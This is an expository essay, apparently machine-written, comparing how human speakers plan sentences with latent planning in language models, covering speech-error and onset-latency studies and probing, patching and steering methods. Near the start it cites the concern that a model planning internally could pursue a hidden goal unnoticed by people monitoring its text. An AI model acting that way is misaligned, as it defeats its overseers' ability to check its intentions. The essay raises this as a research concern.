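# Planning ahead in language models and in human speakers

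## How people produce sentences and how language models produce text

In the study of language, planning means preparing a later part of an utterance before producing an earlier part. Psycholinguists, who study how people speak and understand language, have looked for planning in people for more than a century, first in slips of the tongue and later in the time people take to start a sentence. In the past few years, computer scientists have begun to look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which output text one small piece at a time. In both, researchers want to know the planning scope, or how much of an utterance is ready before its first word comes out.

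The answer matters somewhat in practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden goal without the people monitoring its text noticing.

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word. A person or language model that reliably gets "an" right in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" must therefore have some information about "accountant" before producing that word.

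### From a thought to a spoken sentence

In the standard account of speaking, a speaker starts with a message, encodes it grammatically and then phonologically, and articulates it. The psychologist Merrill Garrett outlined this account in the 1970s from speech errors. Willem Levelt expanded it to book length in *Speaking* (1989), and Kathryn Bock and Levelt gave a compact version in *Language Production* (1994).

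The message is what the speaker intends to convey, before any choice of words. Levelt gives the example of a student in a college interview. An academic asked him whether *Othello* was a tragedy of circumstance or of character, some minutes after another interviewer had asked nearly the same question. After a long silence, the student answered that he didn't know the play well enough. Levelt thinks the student probably spent the silence deciding whether to remind the interviewers of the earlier question or politely confess ignorance again. Such a decision comes before any choice of wording. For the accountant sentence, the message would contain a kind of person, the handling of financial records, and the claim that such a person has a certain profession.

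In grammatical encoding, the speaker finds words for the message and gives them roles and an order. She first retrieves each word's lemma, an entry that holds its meaning and grammar but not its sound. The lemma for "accountant" marks it as a countable noun, which is why it needs an article. She then makes "someone who handles financial records" the subject, puts the phrases in order and adds endings such as the "-s" of "handles". Speech errors suggest that grammar already constrains the search for words. In a collection by the psychologist Joseph Stemberger, 99.7% of wrongly chosen words were the same part of speech as the intended word. A speaker who means "accountant" might say "auditor" by mistake, but would hardly ever say a verb.

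Phonological encoding supplies the sounds. Bock and Levelt's best evidence for separating it from the lemma is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people know which word they want but cannot retrieve its form. The choice between "a" and "an" has to wait for this step because neither meaning nor grammar determines it. But the sound of a noun can matter surprisingly early. Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010), in *A purple giraffe is faster than a purple elephant*, found that people start a phrase more slowly when its article differs from the one the noun would take alone. "Elephant" alone takes "an", so in "a purple elephant" the last word was active enough to interfere with the first.

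The muscles carry out articulation. The speaker also listens to her own speech, including words she has not yet said aloud. For example, Levelt recorded someone who said "a v-, a horizontal line", apparently catching the error "vertical" at its first sound.

*Back to the Future* (2025) describes this framework as still widely assumed, but its details are disputed. Bock and Levelt assumed that each step takes information only from the step directly above it, and admitted that most of their colleagues did not share this view. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* (van de Velde and Meyer, 2014) describes rival models in which speakers go from message to sentence structure in one step, so a word can come early in the sentence simply because it was easy to find.

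### Starting before the sentence is ready

Speakers have to prepare some words while pronouncing others. If they finished each step for the whole sentence before beginning the next, conversation would be mostly silence. Preparing and speaking one word at a time would also cause frequent silences. Van de Velde and Meyer cite an estimate of 600 milliseconds for encoding a single word and preparing its first syllable, while Dutch speakers in conversation produce 4.23 syllables a second, or one about every 240 milliseconds.

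Levelt, following the work of Gerard Kempen and Edward Hoenkamp, calls this incremental production. Each step starts on whatever fragment the previous step has delivered. Someone who says "John played in Amsterdam last week" may be pronouncing "John played" while encoding "in Amsterdam" and just starting to think of "last week". In *Grammatical encoding*, Ferreira (2019) likewise describes grammatical encoding as beginning once part of the message is ready. The speaker of the accountant sentence could start with "Someone who handles" while still searching for the name of the profession.

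The steps can overlap only if they don't compete for attention, so Levelt treats everything after the message as largely automatic. If every step needed attention, he remarks, speaking would be more like playing chess, with occasional visible moves separated by long silences. Early fragments must also depend little on later ones, though some dependence is unavoidable. "Sixteen" on its own is stressed on the second syllable, but in "sixteen dollars" the stress moves to the first, so the speaker needs the stress pattern of "dollars" before saying "sixteen". In German, "last week" comes before "in Amsterdam", so a speaker who thinks of the place first has to hold it back.

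How much lookahead each step needs is an empirical question, and the amount may well differ from step to step. Michel Lange and Laganaro (2014) explain in *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases* that, in theories like Levelt's, speakers plan grammar and word choice further ahead than sound. The experiments they review give widely different estimates of how far ahead speakers plan. Van de Velde and Meyer conclude from earlier studies that planning scope varies with the speaker, the sentence and the time pressure.

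### From a text to the next token

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The list at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a layer of a transformer has two main components. The first, attention, brings information to each position only from that position and earlier ones. The network computes a weight for each of these positions and adds up their contributions in proportion to the weights. The second component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. Both components add their results to the existing list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual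 stream.

At the top of the stack the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a score zₜ for every token t in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A separate piece of software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or simply takes the most probable one. It appends the token to the text, and the network runs again. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the network might assign most of the probability to "an" and some to "a". If "an" comes up, the next run starts from a text that ends in "an", and "accountant" is now a likely continuation.

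*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contrasts human speech, which is incremental throughout, with the transformer, which can process many words in parallel. A transformer can pass all the words of a prompt through a layer together because they already exist, but it cannot do this with the text it is producing, because the software must sample each token before it can enter the network.

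Sampling has no obvious counterpart in Levelt's account. Suppose a model's hidden states strongly favour "accountant", but the model samples "a" instead of "an". Unlike the speaker who took back "vertical", the model cannot take back the token, so it has to continue from "a", perhaps with "bookkeeper". Preparation in the hidden states can make a word more probable but cannot guarantee it.

### Why a fixed amount of work per token leaves room for planning

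A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so a model that has to answer at once cannot take extra time to think first. This has led some researchers to doubt that it could plan at all. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, grant that the objection also applies to planning in hidden states, but reply that preparing a few words ahead is much easier. People are generally poor planners and still plan ahead when they speak, and a rhyme, for instance, does not require much planning ability.

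Attention also makes the hidden states at earlier positions available at later ones, so the model can still use them after it has output a token. If the network has already arrived at something like "accountant" at the word "records", it can use that at "is" to favour "an", and again at "an" to produce the noun. Researchers use the term "pre-caching" for computation at one position that is useful only at a later one. By the time a model with L layers outputs the next token after a text of n tokens, it has done n × L layers' worth of computation, and much of this is available at the last position.

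A hidden state at one layer of a language model can affect later positions only from the next layer upwards. However long the text is, the model therefore can't perform a chain of dependent steps longer than its number of layers, unless it writes out an intermediate result as a token, which then becomes input to the first layer. So the fixed number of layers limits how complex an unwritten plan can be, but not how many words ahead it can reach.

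Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan stated in that text is explicit. Maar and colleagues call planning in a model's hidden states implicit planning, and Hanna and Ameisen call it latent planning.

### What counts as latent planning

Reading "accountant" off a model's hidden state at "is" does not show that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably decode many future numbers from its hidden states because the sequence is predictable, but the model only has to add two to the last number at each step.

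They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. Given an input of n tokens, a model plans if it has a representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that lead up to it and fit it.

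In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" at "is" would have to cause the model to produce both "an", the next token, and "accountant", the token after that.

The second condition excludes many cases in which a model represents a later word in advance. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as early as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would have output "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning. A psycholinguist would say that if a speaker has "Austin" ready while she is saying "Texas", the word is within her planning scope, whether or not it changes the words in between. A study that reports no backward planning in models therefore has not shown that they represent only the next word.

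Terms also differ among the papers on language models. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later token, and backward planning as using that representation to produce the tokens before the later one. Their separate definition of *successful* planning requires both a causal effect and intermediate tokens that make the goal more likely. A representation with no causal effect could therefore count as forward planning under their definition but fail Hanna and Ameisen's test.

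### Probes, activation patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. She might collect the hidden state at "is" from many sentences about professions, label each with the noun the model went on to output, and train the probe to predict that noun. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the hidden state, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen note that earlier work has found probes decoding information that plays no part in the model's output. This could easily happen with the accountant sentence. The hidden state will reflect the words "financial records" in the prompt, and the probe, rather than the network, may be working out the profession from them. A failed probe is also weak evidence, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a small classifier.

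Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, say "Someone who flies passenger planes is", and saves a hidden state. She then runs the accountant prompt and replaces the hidden state at the same position and layer with the saved one. If "a" becomes more likely than "an", something in the saved state affects the choice of article. But a hidden state carries many things at once, and the change could come from "pilot", the general topic of aviation, or just an instruction to output "a". The researcher can't tell which from the article alone, so it helps to let the model continue and see which noun follows. If the patch has no effect, the model may hold the same information at other positions as well.

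Steering is more selective. The researcher adds a chosen direction to a hidden state and observes what the model outputs. In one task used by Maar and colleagues, the model answers questions whose answers are nouns, in pairs such as "eye" and "heart" where one noun takes "an" and the other "a". To get a direction, they average the hidden states at the end of the questions for each noun, take the difference between the two averages and multiply it by 1.5. They then add the result at a single token of a new question and check both the noun and the article before it. Since they change only one position, any effect several tokens later must have come through the model's own computation. Steering alone can't show that the model relies on this direction when nobody interferes, because a strong enough intervention may produce behaviour that never arises otherwise.

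For that reason it is useful to remove features as well as add them. Features are directions that an auxiliary model has found in the network's computations, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. They did the same to randomly chosen features, to check whether any disturbance of the network would have the same effect. If removing a feature spoils a correct answer, and removing random ones mostly does not, the model was using that feature.

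### Starting from a message or from a text

These methods don't directly address the largest difference between the two processes, which is that a speaker starts from a message and a model starts from a text. A transformer has no part dedicated to forming a message for another part to put into words. The same layers do all the processing, and there may be no separate message stage.

Something like a message could still form in the hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen report that the features involved in planning a noun seemed to stand for that noun wherever it occurred, whether or not the model was planning, which is evidence against a special store for plans. In a Spanish task, where a model had to output phrases such as "el pulpo" ("the octopus"), the features also fired on the English word for the animal, so the model had perhaps prepared something closer to a concept than to a Spanish noun.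 That would not be enough for a message in Levelt's terms, because a message also includes who does what to whom, what the topic is and what the speaker wants to achieve.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's intentions fix what her words mean on a given occasion, that language models have no such intentions, and that their output therefore has no meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects the conclusion but agrees that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Both papers use a demanding notion of intention that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, in which the speaker intends to change the hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention. A model could lack such intentions and still represent what it is about to output before the words are settled.

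People who start a sentence before finding its last word usually still know what they mean, so their planning scope can be much wider for meaning than for words. But a researcher who finds no trace of a later word in a language model can't assume that the model already represents the meaning.

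## How far ahead speakers plan before they start a sentence

People asked to describe a simple picture in one sentence usually take a second or two to start speaking. Psycholinguists study how far ahead speakers plan mainly by finding out what they do in that time. They make a later part of the sentence harder or easier to produce and check whether this changes when the person starts speaking.

### Onset latencies, distractor words and eye movements

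Onset latency is the time from when a picture appears to the first sound of the sentence describing it. Suppose people have to say "The dog and the boat are above the kite". On some trials the boat is a schooner, which they could also call a ship or a sailboat, and choosing among several names takes time. If they take longer to start saying "The dog" on those trials, they must have been choosing the second noun before they began. If they start just as quickly, they probably chose it after they started speaking.

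Finding no delay is weaker evidence than finding one, because a speaker may start planning a word and begin the sentence before finishing that work. Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, also point out that the time before the first word includes forming the message, choosing words and building the structure, so a delay alone does not show which level of planning caused it.

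Picture-word interference helps to separate the levels. The speaker describes pictures while seeing or hearing a distractor, a word she has to ignore. A distractor with a related meaning, such as "sword" for a picture of an arrow, usually slows her down, many researchers think because the two words compete for selection. A distractor with similar sounds usually speeds her up. To find out how far ahead she plans, the experimenter chooses a distractor related to a later word in the sentence and measures how long she takes to start speaking. If "sword" delays the start of a sentence that ends with "arrow", she was already selecting "arrow" when she began.

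Eye-tracking studies rely on people's tendency to look at whatever they are preparing to name. *Scope of Message Planning* (Konopka, 2025) describes where speakers usually look when they describe a picture of an action, such as a thief stealing a painting. At first their eyes may move back and forth between the thief and the painting, which researchers take as a sign that they are working out who is doing what to whom. After about half a second, their eyes settle on the thief while they find the word, then move to the painting before they start speaking. Researchers disagree about whether speakers stop looking to work out the message before they start looking to find the words.

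### Sums with and without a deadline

Arithmetic is a good test case because the experimenter can control how hard the end of the sentence is to work out. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, had American students add pairs of two-digit numbers. One group said only the sum, another said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". A column, either the tens or the ones, counted as hard if it added up to more than five. For example, 21 + 22 is easy in both columns, 21 + 26 has hard ones, 21 + 62 has hard tens, and 21 + 66 is hard in both.

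If speakers plan the whole sentence, they work out the sum before they start speaking. Difficulty in either the tens or the ones should then delay the start, even of "The answer is forty-seven", which begins with the same three words for every problem. Once they start, the difficulty of the sum should no longer affect their pace. A strictly incremental speaker would begin "The answer is" immediately and calculate while saying it. She would start equally quickly on every problem, but on hard problems she would stretch those three words or pause after them. If the sentence began with the sum, she would need the tens before starting but could leave the ones until she was saying "forty".

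An earlier study by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues (1998) gave some reason to expect incremental speech. They asked French and Dutch speakers to say the answers to sums such as 21 + 4. French speakers, who say the tens first, began answering 56 milliseconds sooner when the problem read 21 + 4 than when it read 4 + 21. Dutch speakers, whose word for 25 is literally "five and twenty", began 51 milliseconds sooner with 4 + 21. When both groups typed their answers in digits, the difference between the languages disappeared. People seemed to calculate first whichever digit they had to say first.

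The students in Ferreira and Swets' first experiment behaved as if they planned the whole answer before speaking. A harder tens column raised the average time before they spoke from 2,194 to 2,397 milliseconds, and a harder ones column raised it from 2,159 to 2,433. The average was almost the same for the three kinds of answer (2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds), so students who began with "The answer is" waited about as long as those who began with the sum. They took between 442 and 485 milliseconds to say "The answer is", whether the problem was easy or hard, and were slightly faster when the tens column was hard.

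The students in the first experiment had no reason to hurry. In the second, 50 others heard a loud beep unless they began "The answer is" before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out, which took two to four seconds. On the same problems, the average delay before speaking fell from 2,281 to 634 milliseconds, and 96% of the answers were still correct. Difficulty in the tens place no longer delayed the start, and difficulty in the ones place delayed it by 26 milliseconds, compared with 274 in the first experiment.

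With the deadline, students did much of the calculation while speaking. They took 771 milliseconds to say "The answer is" when the ones digit was hard to work out and 729 when it was easy. They also took longer to say a tens word like "forty" when they still had a hard ones digit to work out, at 524 milliseconds instead of 435. The whole sentence lasted about half a second longer than without the deadline, but students finished it about a second sooner, counting from when the problem appeared.

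Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can plan and talk at the same time, and that they can strategically control how much they do so. They also take the 26 milliseconds as evidence that even hurried speakers plan something all the way to the last word. This second conclusion is less secure, because the students on average started well over a second before the earliest possible beep and could have done some of this planning by choice. The experiment also provides little evidence about planning words, because working out a sum is part of forming the message, and a student who has worked out that the answer is 47 has not necessarily retrieved the word "forty-seven".

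### How much of the message is ready

There are two main accounts of how people build the message for an ordinary sentence. According to linear incrementality, someone describing the theft could start with just the idea of the thief, find the word for it, and only then think about the stealing and the painting. According to hierarchical incrementality, the speaker first grasps the whole event as a theft involving a man and a painting, then finds the words one after another.

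Konopka tested these accounts with 51 English speakers and 64 pictures, one of which showed a tailor cutting a dress. In half of the trials, a second dress hung nearby, so the speaker had to specify which one she meant, as either "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". The tailor and the cutting stayed the same. Because speakers can mention the dress last in English, they had little reason to think about it early.

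The speakers did so anyway. Within the first 600 milliseconds, they were already looking at the tailor less often when there were two dresses. They began their sentences about two seconds after the picture appeared, and the second dress delayed the start by an estimated 156 milliseconds. A dress with sleeves delayed it by about 150 milliseconds compared with a plain one. But sleeves also caused a delay when there was only one dress and nobody needed to mention them, so at least part of that delay must come from looking at a more complicated picture.

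Having to say "with sleeves" instead of "long" did not reliably add a delay by itself. When the sentence needed one of these longer descriptions and the object was hard to name, speakers looked more at the tailor in the early period, as if they were putting off dealing with the object. Konopka concludes that the early message contains both characters and perhaps a tag marking one of them as needing more description, which the speaker works out later.

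The 156 milliseconds may reflect only that a second dress is one more thing to look at, and the experiment had no comparable pictures in which speakers could ignore an extra object. Konopka replies that the effect on gaze lasted well beyond the first 600 milliseconds and that gaze also depended on the length of the phrase for the dress, which a merely eye-catching object would not explain. Before starting a short sentence about a visible event, speakers typically seem to have planned the message in outline to the end. How much further ahead they would plan in a long story or an argument is much less clear.

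### How many words are ready

The best-known evidence that speakers prepare a whole phrase comes from Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon (1999). They had people describe moving pictures with sentences such as "The dog and the foot move above the kite" and "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences name the same three things in the same order. Zhao and Yang report that people took longer to start when the first phrase contained two nouns. If speakers had prepared either the entire sentence or just the first noun, they should have started both kinds of sentence at about the same time. Smith and Wheeldon therefore concluded that speakers prepare the subject phrase.

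However, Wheeldon and Paul Allum found in 2007 that people start "The dog above the flower is red" sooner than "The dog and the flower are both red", although both subjects contain two nouns. The same difference appeared in Japanese, where "above the flower" comes before the main noun, "dog", so speakers are probably not just preparing the main noun. Allum and Wheeldon proposed that, before they start, speakers prepare whatever fills one role in the message. In the second example, the dog and the flower together fill the role of the things that are red, whereas in the first, "above the flower" only helps to identify the dog.

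Zenzi Griffin (2001) found a much smaller planning scope using the design from the schooner example. Her speakers said sentences of the form "The A and the B are above the C", and she varied how many names each of the three pictures could have. Only the number of names for the first picture affected how long speakers took to start talking. Griffin concluded that fluent speakers often choose their nouns one at a time, even within a phrase.

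Zhao and Yang reached the same conclusion with a different method. People name pictures more slowly when all the pictures in a set belong to one category, such as fruit, than when the set is mixed. Zhao and Yang had Chinese speakers say sentences like "The chair and the boat are both red" and recorded their brain activity. Speakers started later and their brain responses changed when the first pictures named all came from one category, but not when the second pictures did. Each speaker had used the same few pictures and the same sentence form many times in a row, which should have made it easy to prepare both nouns, so this is fairly strong evidence that speakers in that task didn't plan both nouns before they started to speak.

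These results may conflict less than they seem to. Before saying "The dog and the foot move", a speaker has to notice that the two are moving together and decide to join them in one subject. This could take extra time even if she hasn't yet retrieved the word "foot". Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) make the related complaint that studies of this kind typically do not establish whether speakers are preparing the message or the sentence. If so, speakers have the structure of the first phrase ready when they start, but not necessarily all of its nouns.

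Speakers do sometimes begin selecting a second noun before they start to speak, however. Antje Meyer (1996) had Dutch speakers produce phrases like "the arrow and the bag" while presenting distractors related in meaning to one of the nouns. Distractors for either noun delayed the start. Griffin and others also found that people start later when the first noun is short, and Konopka replicated this. A long word gives the speaker time to prepare the next one while she is saying it, so when the word is short, she apparently does some of that work beforehand. Speakers therefore typically select between one noun and the whole first phrase before they start.

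### How many sounds are ready

Meyer also tried distractors that sounded like one of the two nouns. Those that sounded like "arrow" made speakers start sooner, but those that sounded like "bag" did not. Her speakers had apparently begun to select the second noun without retrieving its sounds. This agrees with Levelt's theory, in which phonological encoding always handles one phonological word at a time, meaning a stressed word and the unstressed words attached to it. In a 1997 experiment by Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri, Dutch speakers answered questions such as "What do you seek?" with sentences such as "I seek the water". The complexity of the first phonological word affected how soon they began, but the complexity of the others did not.

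Other experiments point to a wider scope. Albert Costa and Alfonso Caramazza found that people started saying an adjective-noun phrase sooner when a distractor sounded like its last word, in both English and Spanish. Tatiana Schnur found such an effect even for "ball" in "The girl kicks the ball". Speakers of some languages also have to look ahead to pronounce a word correctly. The last consonant of the French word "grand" is usually silent, but speakers pronounce it as a "t" in "grand ami" ("great friend") because "ami" begins with a vowel. English speakers also need to know how the next word begins to choose between "a" and "an".

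The studies probably disagree for several reasons, one of which is the language tested. In the experiments that Michel Lange and Laganaro review, effects beyond the first word are common in English and German and rarer in French and Italian, where most adjectives follow the noun. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Costa and Caramazza found an effect on the second word in Spanish, and Herbert Schriefers and Encarna Teruel found none in German.

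The tasks also differ. Participants often repeat one sentence frame throughout the session, changing only the nouns, and many have to read distractor words at the same time. Jaeger, Furth and Hilliard (2012), in *Incremental Phonological Encoding during Unscripted Sentence Production*, avoided both. Their 51 speakers watched short clips of people giving things to each other and described them in their own words. When neighbouring words began with the same sound, as in "handed the hammer", speakers slowed down or stumbled just before them. So the sounds of two content words can be active together in fairly natural speech. But these disruptions could occur mid-sentence, so the result shows how far ahead speakers plan sounds while talking, but not what they had ready before the first word.

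Shared sounds slowed Jaeger's speakers down, but in many distractor experiments they speed people up. In one German study, a distractor that sounded like the first word helped speakers, while one that sounded like the last word hindered them. If both effects occur in the same experiment, they could cancel out, and the researcher would see no effect on the later word even though speakers were preparing it.

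Michel Lange and Laganaro found that results also depend on the speakers. They asked French speakers to name pictures with phrases such as "grand chat" ("big cat") and "chat rouge" ("red cat"). On average, only distractors that sounded like the first word helped. In a second experiment with more people, they compared those who generally started quickly with those who started slowly. Distractors that sounded like the first word helped both groups, but distractors that sounded like the second word helped only the slow group. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results by testing different people.

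### A fixed unit or a flexible scope

Researchers have proposed several units as the fixed amount that speakers prepare, including Levelt's phonological word, Smith and Wheeldon's subject phrase, and Allum and Wheeldon's functional phrase (the part of a sentence that fills one role in the message). A fixed unit is appealing because a speaker would never have to decide how much to plan. But many researchers now think the amount varies with the situation, and four kinds of evidence support this view.

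Time pressure is the clearest influence on how far ahead speakers plan. Nearly all of Ferreira and Swets' students worked out the sum before they started speaking, until they had to answer before a beep. Wheeldon and Lahiri found the reverse change in their Dutch speakers. When people were told to prepare carefully before answering, how long they took to start speaking depended on the complexity of the whole sentence, and no longer just on that of the first phonological word.

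People also seem to plan further ahead when the beginning of the sentence takes little effort. Van de Velde and Meyer describe an experiment in which people said either "The frog is next to the mug" or "The red frog is next to the red mug". Speakers who used only one kind of sentence were sensitive to distractors for both nouns, but the effect of distractors for the second noun was weaker when speakers had to switch between the two kinds. In another experiment, with sentences like "The saw and the axe are above the cup", the second noun interfered with the first only if speakers had just used the same structure and the words were easy to retrieve.

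Speakers differ in how they prepare words as well as sounds. In the frog experiments, distractors related to "mug" delayed slow starters more than fast ones. Slow starters also make more subject-verb agreement errors, perhaps because they hold more words in mind at once. It is hard to tell whether people start slowly because they plan more, or whether they are slow for some other reason and so give the later word more time to become active.

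van de Velde and Meyer themselves had Dutch speakers recall sentences like "The waiter serves the customer the meal". Some of the verbs allow two orders of the nouns about equally, and others strongly favour one. How common the second noun was affected the start only with the flexible verbs, and mainly in slow speakers. This supports a scope that depends on both the speaker and the verb. However, how common the *first* noun was had no effect in a parallel experiment, which is odd if speakers were preparing as far as the second.

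The evidence from comparing languages is more indirect. Andriy Myachykov and colleagues compared speakers of English with speakers of Russian, which allows many more word orders. The Russian speakers took longer to start describing the same pictures and looked away from the subject earlier relative to naming it, as though they were planning more of the sentence in advance. But van de Velde and Meyer note that this links the number of available word orders to the effort at the start of the sentence and does not measure how far ahead the speakers planned. Schriefers and Teruel's comparison of German and French is more direct. A distractor related in meaning to the second word of a noun phrase affected the German speakers, who say the adjective before the noun, but not the French speakers, who say the noun first.

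Researchers who argue for a particular planning unit can still accept that the scope of planning is flexible. Zhao and Yang do, but suggest that speakers may prefer a certain unit in a given situation. The remaining disagreement is about how much speakers usually plan and the least they can plan before starting. The effects of deadlines and instructions are hard to reconcile with a single unit that holds for every speaker and situation. Most of the results fit a habit of preparing one noun or phrase, and preparing more when speakers have time and the words come easily.

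It is still unclear how little speakers can plan before they start a sentence. In Schriefers and Teruel's German experiments with phrases such as "red ball", distractors that shared only the second syllable of the first word did not help speakers start sooner either. They concluded that people may sometimes start speaking before retrieving all the sounds of even the first word.

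## Slips of the tongue in which a later word or sound comes too early

Speakers sometimes say a word or sound that belongs later in the sentence. These slips of the tongue, unlike onset latencies, are evidence of what people prepare while they are already talking.

Rudolf Meringer, a linguist in Vienna, published an estimated 8,800 slips of the tongue in two books, in 1895 and 1908. For each slip, he recorded the speaker's date of birth, education, health and tiredness. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, Fromkin (1971) used more than 600 errors that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted over three years, but did not include these details about the speakers.

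### Anticipations, perseverations and exchanges

In an anticipation, the speaker says something too early, as in "cuff of coffee" for "cup of coffee", an example from Fromkin's collection. In a perseveration, the speaker repeats something she has already said, as in "gave the goy" for "gave the boy". In an exchange, two elements swap places, as in "the nipper is zarrow" for "the zipper is narrow". Whole words can move in the same ways.

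A speaker who said "cuff of coffee" instead of "cup of coffee" had not yet said "coffee", so the "f" probably came from a word the speaker was still preparing. This slip alone could be a coincidence, since "cuff" is an ordinary word that the speaker might have picked by mistake. Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for "alsho share" instead of "also share", because "alsho" is not a word. Most of the sound errors in Fromkin's collection were anticipations. Perseverations, in which an earlier word or sound is repeated, are not evidence of planning, because the speaker has already said what intrudes.

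Researchers can't always tell an anticipation from an exchange. One speaker said "tathy", stopped, and started again with "Kathy can type". Without the correction, the sentence might have continued "can kype", which would have made the slip an exchange. In either case the "t" of "type" was active two words early, so the uncertainty affects the counts of each type of error more than the conclusion that speakers plan ahead.

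Exchanges are even more informative. The speaker who said "nipper" had the "n" of "narrow" ready too early, then put the unused "z" where the "n" should have gone. She seems to have prepared places for the sounds as well as the sounds themselves.

### How far words and sounds travel

Merrill Garrett based his account of speaking largely on exchanges, errors in which two parts of a sentence swap places. In *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975), he analysed about 3,400 speech errors that he and his colleague Stefanie Shattuck had collected. One speaker said "I broke a dinghy in the stay yesterday" instead of "I broke a stay in the dinghy yesterday". Another said "give my bath a hot back" instead of "give my back a hot bath". In both cases, the swapped nouns were several words apart.

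Garrett's counts show how differently words and sounds behave:

| | Sounds exchanged between words | Whole words exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 119 | 97 |
| Both in the same clause | 110 | 80 |
| Both words of the same class | 23 | 84 |
| At least two words in between | 11 | 48 |

When speakers exchanged whole words, they usually swapped a noun with a noun or a verb with a verb. The two words belonged to the same class in all 17 exchanges that crossed a clause boundary. Sound exchanges mostly involved neighbouring words, or words with one other word between them, whatever their class. In a later count by Garrett, cited by Bock and Levelt, 19% of word exchanges took place within a single phrase, compared with 87% of sound exchanges.

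The table overstates the difference in distance, because Garrett left out 72 errors in which two neighbouring words came in the wrong order. He couldn't tell whether the speaker had exchanged the words or moved just one. But even if all 72 were exchanges, 28% of word exchanges would have at least two words in between, compared with 9% of sound exchanges.

Word class may explain part of the remaining difference. If a noun can only change places with another noun, it usually has to move past a few words, while a sound can move to the adjacent word. The long word exchanges still show that speakers had the distant word available. If they had the sounds of a whole clause equally ready, they should sometimes exchange sounds over long distances too, but only two of Garrett's sound exchanges had three or more words in between.

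Garrett concluded that the two kinds of exchange happen at different levels. Speakers exchange words while assigning them grammatical roles, when they are preparing several phrases together, and exchange sounds later, while putting a shorter stretch of the sentence into its final order. He also had 46 exchanges in which word stems swapped but their endings stayed in place, such as "pushing busters" for "busting pushers". Although whole stems moved, most of these exchanges covered short distances and occurred without regard to word class, as the sound exchanges did, so Garrett assigned them to the later level.

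Antje Meyer's distractor experiment supports the same conclusion, since her speakers had begun to select "bag" in "the arrow and the bag" without retrieving its sounds. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* (Mascelloni, Zamparelli and colleagues, 2019) also cites speech errors as the evidence that speakers plan words further ahead than sounds in Garrett's model. Slips also can't show how much a speaker had ready before the first word. The speaker who said "dinghy" too early had it available by the fourth word of the sentence, but may not have had it when saying "I".

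### Articles that fit the slip

When a slip changes the word after "a" or "an", the article changes to fit the new word. Fromkin recorded "an arrent curgument" for "a current argument" and "a meeting arathon" for "an eating marathon". Garrett reports "a money's aunt" for "an aunt's money". About 20 of the errors he reports clearly required such an adjustment in pronunciation, and the speakers made it every time.

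Speakers therefore seem to choose between "a" and "an" after they have put the sounds in order, even when that order is wrong. So a correct "an" is limited evidence of planning in people, because a speaker who says "an accountant" needn't have known how the noun begins until she said the article.

### How practice and speed change the errors

Researchers measure how often speakers anticipate, as opposed to perseverate, with the anticipatory proportion, or AP:

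AP = anticipations / (anticipations + perseverations)

*Speech Errors Across the Lifespan* (Vousden and Maylor, 2006) cites an anticipatory proportion (AP) of 0.75 for a collection of everyday slips by people without language disorders. A man with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, had an AP of 0.32.

The psychologist Gary Dell explains both kinds of error with spreading activation. In his theory, words and sounds are units in a network, and each active unit passes some of its activation to the units connected to it. The speaker produces whichever suitable unit is most active at that moment. This is usually the right one, but sometimes a unit that is due soon, or one the speaker has just used, is more active.

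In 1997 Dell, Burger and Svec reduced this idea to a small mathematical model. It has a plan for the phrase, connected with the same strength, w, to the elements that the speaker has already said, is saying now and will say next. A second component keeps track of the order and multiplies the signal from the plan by a different amount for each:

- past: 0 × w
- present: 1 × w
- future: b × w, where b is a fraction between 0 and 1

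Suppose someone wants to say "foot and mouth". While she prepares "foot", the plan activates its "f" fully and the "m" of "mouth" partly, so that the "m" will be ready when she needs it. If the "m" becomes more active than the "f" too soon, she says "moot and mouth". When she gets to "mouth", the plan no longer activates the "f", but some of its activation remains, so she may say "foot and fouth".

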